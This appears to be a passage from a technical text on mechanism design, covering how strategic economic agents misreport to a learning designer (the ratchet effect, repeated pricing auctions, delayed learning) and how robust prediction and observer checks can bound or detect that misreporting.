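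Suppose an agent chooses x in each of two rounds and each time minimises (x − 3)²/2 + px, where p is the charge per unit. The designer wants the agent to choose 1 and knows the formula except for the 3, the agent's ideal point. In the first round, the designer charges nothing and takes the agent's choice to be its ideal point. In the second round, the designer sets the charge that would make an agent with that ideal point choose 1, or charges nothing if the agent's first choice was 1 or less.

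| Agent | First choice | Second charge | Second choice | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Looks ahead | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

An agent that looks ahead loses 2 in the first round by acting like an agent that needs no charge, then chooses 3 in the second. If it misrepresented itself less and faced a charge of p, its total loss would be 2 + p, so it does best to bring the charge down to zero. An agent that gives the second round half as much weight as the first chooses 2 in both rounds.

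Extra rounds can make the deception harder to notice. Suppose there are ten rounds, and after each one the designer recalculates the ideal point from the latest choice. The agent's best plan is then to choose 1 in the first nine rounds and 3 in the last. For nine rounds, the data perfectly fit an agent whose ideal point is 1, and the designer gets the action it wants without charging anything. But the agent chooses 1 only to avoid a future charge, so it goes back to 3 once the designer stops updating.

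The same thing can happen in a search that never estimates utilities. In the earlier example of one search step, the regulator found Pareto gaps of 0.50 and 0.46 and moved each part of the charge by 0.05. Suppose one firm's unused allowance determined both gaps. If that firm had used 0.05 less power in the first trial and 0.05 more in the second, the gaps would have been 0.55 and 0.41, and the regulator would have moved each part by 0.175. Small departures from the firm's best power reduce its utility very little.

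Snow and Krishnamurthy say that their convergence theorem does not cover agents who try to build a reputation or anticipate updates. The proof treats the gap as a fixed function of φ, but with such agents the gap also depends on the history of rules and play. Snow and Krishnamurthy expect that proving convergence in this case would require substantially different tools.

### The ratchet effect

Economists knew this problem from central planning long before anyone automated the updates. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes using current performance to set future targets as almost universal in economic planning. A firm that does well this year gets a harder target next year. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) show in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that firms therefore produce too little, and that a planner may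 have to pay more for extra output than would be optimal in a single period.

Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study a regulator that sees a firm's costs but not its efficiency or its effort. The regulator sets a payment scheme, watches the firm for one period and then sets a new scheme. They prove that if efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme leads firms at every level of efficiency to reveal that level through their costs.

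Part of the reason is that a small lie loses an agent little compared with what it saves later. In the two-round example, an agent that chooses 2.9 instead of 3 loses 0.005 in the first round and saves 0.105 in the second. As the lie gets smaller, the loss shrinks with the square of its size while the saving shrinks roughly in proportion, so some lie is worthwhile even for an agent that cares very little about the future.

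If the regulator paid an efficient firm enough to reveal itself, the payment would also attract a slightly less efficient firm, which could imitate the efficient one for one period, keep the payment and then quit.

### Learning prices from the same buyer

A seller that learns from a regular customer faces a similar problem. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a seller that posts a price each round, which the buyer accepts or rejects. If the seller uses a standard no-regret algorithm, a buyer can reject everything above a tiny price until the algorithm lowers its price to that level, which happens sooner if the algorithm learns faster. The seller then has no regret in the usual sense, because no higher price would have sold anything to a buyer behaving that way.

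Amin and colleagues therefore measure strategic regret, the difference between the seller's revenue and what the seller could have earned from a truthful buyer at the best fixed price. When values and prices are between 0 and 1, for any pricing algorithm there is a buyer who causes a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12, where T_γ is the sum of the weights the buyer gives to each round. If the buyer cares about all T rounds equally, the bound is T/12, so the average strategic regret per round never goes to zero.

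The seller can still obtain honest answers by drawing every price at random, because the buyer's choices then have no effect on later prices. The seller would soon have a good estimate of how the buyer's values are distributed. But as Amin and colleagues point out, the seller can't profit from this estimate if the buyer doesn't discount the future, because using it would give the buyer a reason to lie.

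Impatient buyers are easier to learn from. One of the paper's algorithms tries each price for a number of rounds, then charges the price that earned the most. Longer trials give better estimates and discourage lying, because a buyer who lies has to turn down more good offers.

The same trade-off appears in the two-round example if the designer charges only for units above the target, so that the agent pays p(x − 1). With one round of measurement and one round of charging, the agent's total cost is 2 whatever ideal point it pretends to have. If it cares even slightly less about the second round, honesty is its best choice. But if the charge stays in place for ten rounds, the total cost is 20 for an honest agent and 2 for one that pretends. For an agent that weights all rounds equally, lying is unprofitable only if the designer measures for at least as many rounds as it charges.

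Later work looks at more complicated auctions. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys how bidders can manipulate auctions that learn from their bids. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) proposes strategies for several bidders facing a seller that explores first and exploits later. Auctioneers can also exploit bidders who use learning algorithms, and *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) designs algorithms that prevent this.

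### What the remedies cost

A designer can promise not to use what it learns against the agent. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator able to make a binding promise does best to offer the same one-period scheme twice. The firm then has no reason to hide its efficiency, but the regulator gives up the chance to improve the scheme. Such promises are hard to make because one administration usually can't bind the next. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) finds that whether varying prices over time is profitable can depend on how much the designer can promise.

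**Waiting before reacting.** Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study designers that respond only to choices made at least D rounds ago. Suppose the agent's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, and it weights each round γ times as much as the one before. Its payoffs from D rounds ahead onward are then worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) to it today, so it won't give up more than that to mislead the designer.

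With γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings this limit below 0.01. For a firm that plays once a day and discounts the future by 5% a year, the delay would have to be about 277 years. Waiting is therefore more useful with agents who are impatient or likely to leave soon, such as advertisers promoting a film that opens this week.

With the quadratic cost from the example, an agent loses only 0.01 by moving 0.14 away from its best action, so even with a limit of 0.01 the designer needs a learning method that tolerates errors of 0.14. Delay also slows learning. The simplest approach is to run D copies of the learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the designer's losses by D. Haghtalab and colleagues often do much better by collecting choices in batches.

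If a different buyer arrives each round and the price depends only on earlier buyers, nobody gains by lying. The designer then learns about the population rather than about any one agent. This could work for drivers or online shoppers, but a regulator can't replace the four firms in a spectrum market.

With many agents, the designer can weaken the incentive to lie by setting a single charge for everyone from their average first choice, because each agent then has only a small effect on the charge. Suppose n agents all have an ideal point of 3. In equilibrium, each lowers its first choice by 1/(n − 1), so two agents choose 2, while 101 agents choose 2.99. But a single charge may suit agents with different ideal points badly, and if the designer sets a separate charge for each agent, the incentive to lie returns. Agents can also regain influence over the charge by colluding and acting as one.

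A designer's promises can also be more credible when there are many agents. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024), in *Turning the Ratchet*, model an employer with many workers, some of whom can produce at low cost. If the employer breaks a promise to one worker, the others notice and stop revealing their costs. When everyone is patient enough, either nobody ever reveals a low cost or all the low-cost workers do, a few at a time. They have to do so gradually because the employer keeps its promises only while it still has something to learn.

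Each worker who reveals a low cost gets generous pay and heavy work for a time, after which the employer takes the whole surplus. The employer spreads the reward over several periods so that a high-cost worker can't claim to have a low cost, collect a single large payment and leave. The scheme is worthwhile only if the information still to come is worth more than the rewards and the distorted workloads.

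### Several equilibria under the same rules

Play can depend on the past even when nobody looks ahead. Suppose both hunters in the Stag Hunt described earlier are hunting stag, and the designer tries charging them a fee of 0.4 for it. Each hunter now gets 0.6 from stag and would get 0.7 from hare, so both switch to hare. When the designer removes the fee, they keep hunting hare, because a hunter who switched back alone would get nothing. The rules are the same as at the start, but each hunter's payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.6.

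Even a designer who knew the payoffs exactly wouldn't know which equilibrium to expect. With a fee of 0.2, there is one equilibrium where both hunters hunt stag and get 0.8 each, and another where both hunt hare and get 0.6 each. The problem is worse if the designer has to infer the payoffs, because play at one equilibrium may reveal little about payoffs at the other. A designer who only saw stag hunting would never find out what a hunter gets when both hunt hare.

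For the same reason, tuning the rules to observed play guarantees nothing about other equilibria. The designer might correctly conclude that hunters who already hunt stag need no bonus, but a new pair could still settle on hare. To rule that out, the designer would need to promise the payment described earlier to anyone who hunts stag alone.

Snow and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that they fit the mechanism to the strategies in the data and don't try to control other equilibria. This is weaker than their definition of a successful mechanism, which requires every equilibrium to be socially optimal. Having several equilibria can also undermine their convergence theorem, because the gap at a given φ has no single value if it depends on which equilibrium the agents reached first.

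### Putting bounds on a prediction

In *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019) predict a range of outcomes under new rules rather than a single outcome. The usual method infers each agent's type, such as its value for a good, from play under the old rules, and then solves for the equilibrium under the new ones. This works if the analyst has the right formula for payoffs, agents are in equilibrium under both sets of rules, only one set of types fits the data, and the new game has only one equilibrium.

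They relax these assumptions with a tolerance ε. For each recorded action, the analyst chooses a possible type and a possible action under the new rules. Two conditions must hold:

- an agent of that type could have gained at most ε by acting differently under the old rules;
- it could gain at most ε by deviating from its new action, given the new actions assigned to everyone else.

The bounds are the best and worst results among all the combinations that meet both conditions, such as the highest and lowest revenue or welfare. In an auction, ε is an amount of money, so the analyst can ask how large the bidders' mistakes would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

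#### Auctions

Even small mistakes can matter a lot. Peysakhovich and colleagues simulate 1,000 bids from a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. They then predict revenue from a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the other bidder's bid. Without mistakes, the average revenue would be about 0.33.

In the new auction, a bidder who bids Δ below its value loses about Δ²/2 on average. A loss of ε = 0.01, which is a few per cent of what a winner typically gains, therefore allows Δ to be as large as 0.14. If everyone underbids by that much, revenue falls by roughly 0.14. It could fall by about as much again, because the recorded bids might also have come from bidders with lower values who were bidding slightly too much. These bounds are far wider than the sampling error, and recording more auctions wouldn't narrow them.

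In another experiment, the original auction is second-price with a reserve price of 0.5. A bidder with a value below 0.5 gets nothing from any bid under the reserve, so it could bid any amount below 0.5, and its value can't be inferred from the bid. The data therefore give wide bounds on revenue under a lower reserve and narrower bounds under a higher one.

#### School places and group decisions

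The method also shows that some rules produce more useful data than others. In one example, three students compete for places at schools A, B and C, and each gets a payoff of 5 from their first choice, 4 from their second and 0 from their third. Under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as possible, some students who prefer A list B first, because a certain place at B is worth 4 while an equal chance of each school is worth only 3 on average. But students who prefer B would submit the same list.

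Under random serial dictatorship, students choose in a random order and have no reason to lie. In the simulation, Peysakhovich and colleagues find that switching the district to this mechanism could raise truthfulness by 26%, or not at all if the students were already telling the truth. The bounds for the reverse switch are much tighter, because truthful lists reveal the students' preferences.

The same small ε can leave different amounts of uncertainty about what people want, even when both rules being compared are truthful. Suppose a group chooses a point on a line. A person has no reason to lie if the group takes the median of everyone's reports, or if it takes the mean and each person pays for the effect of their report on the others. Under the median rule, though, most false reports don't change the outcome, especially for people with extreme preferences, so they leave the person no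 worse off. Under the mean rule, a false report changes what the person pays.

#### Limits of the bounds

Computing the exact bounds is NP-hard, so Peysakhovich and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts each type and action in response to the rest. If it converges, no single adjustment can make the result worse (or better, for the upper bound), but a combination of adjustments might, so the reported range can be too narrow. The results also depended heavily on which types they allowed. Real people may make systematic mistakes that reduce their payoffs by much more than ε.

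The method works only if the designer knows everything in the payoff formula except the agents' types. It also can't reveal hidden externalities. If types could include terms that depend only on other agents' actions, the welfare bounds would be as wide as the limits the analyst sets on those terms, even with ε = 0.

### Checks an observer can run

#### Repeat old probes

The observer can test whether play depends on timing or history by returning to earlier settings throughout the experiment. With 500 plays each time, sampling error alone could change an action's frequency by about 0.06. A much larger change needs another explanation, which may be as simple as cold weather raising the demand for electricity.

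Agents that look ahead can pass this test while they still expect their choices to count, as in the ten-round example, where the agent chooses 1 nine times in a row. The observer needs some repeats that agents believe will have no consequences, for instance after the designer has fixed the charge for a long period. If play changes sharply as soon as the charge is final, the earlier choices were probably strategic. The agents must also believe that the designer won't reopen the decision because of the test. Having a separate body keep the results until the charge expires may help.

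#### Hold out some mechanisms

The observer can estimate payoffs from play under some settings of the rules and predict play under others before looking at the results. The most useful settings to hold out are those closest to the change the designer is considering. In the auction with a reserve of 0.5, successful predictions at 0.6 and 0.7 would give little evidence that predictions at 0.3 would be accurate.

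A correct prediction supports the model of behaviour but not necessarily the model of welfare. For example, the true and altered payoffs of the two radio firms would both yield correct predictions.

#### Vary the order of the probes

Snow and Krishnamurthy's algorithm runs its probes in the same order every time, so the designer could mistake an effect of the order for an effect of the limits. Changing the order can also expose a second equilibrium. If the designer of the Stag Hunt gradually raises the fee from zero, the hunters switch to hare once it passes 0.3. If the designer then lowers it, they switch back only once the fee has become a subsidy of more than 0.6 for hunting stag. Between that subsidy and the 0.3 fee, the hunters can be hunting either stag or hare at the same fee or subsidy.

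A designer with many separate pairs of hunters can try the fees in a different order with each pair. With only one pair, the designer may have to risk moving the hunters to the worse equilibrium to learn that it exists.
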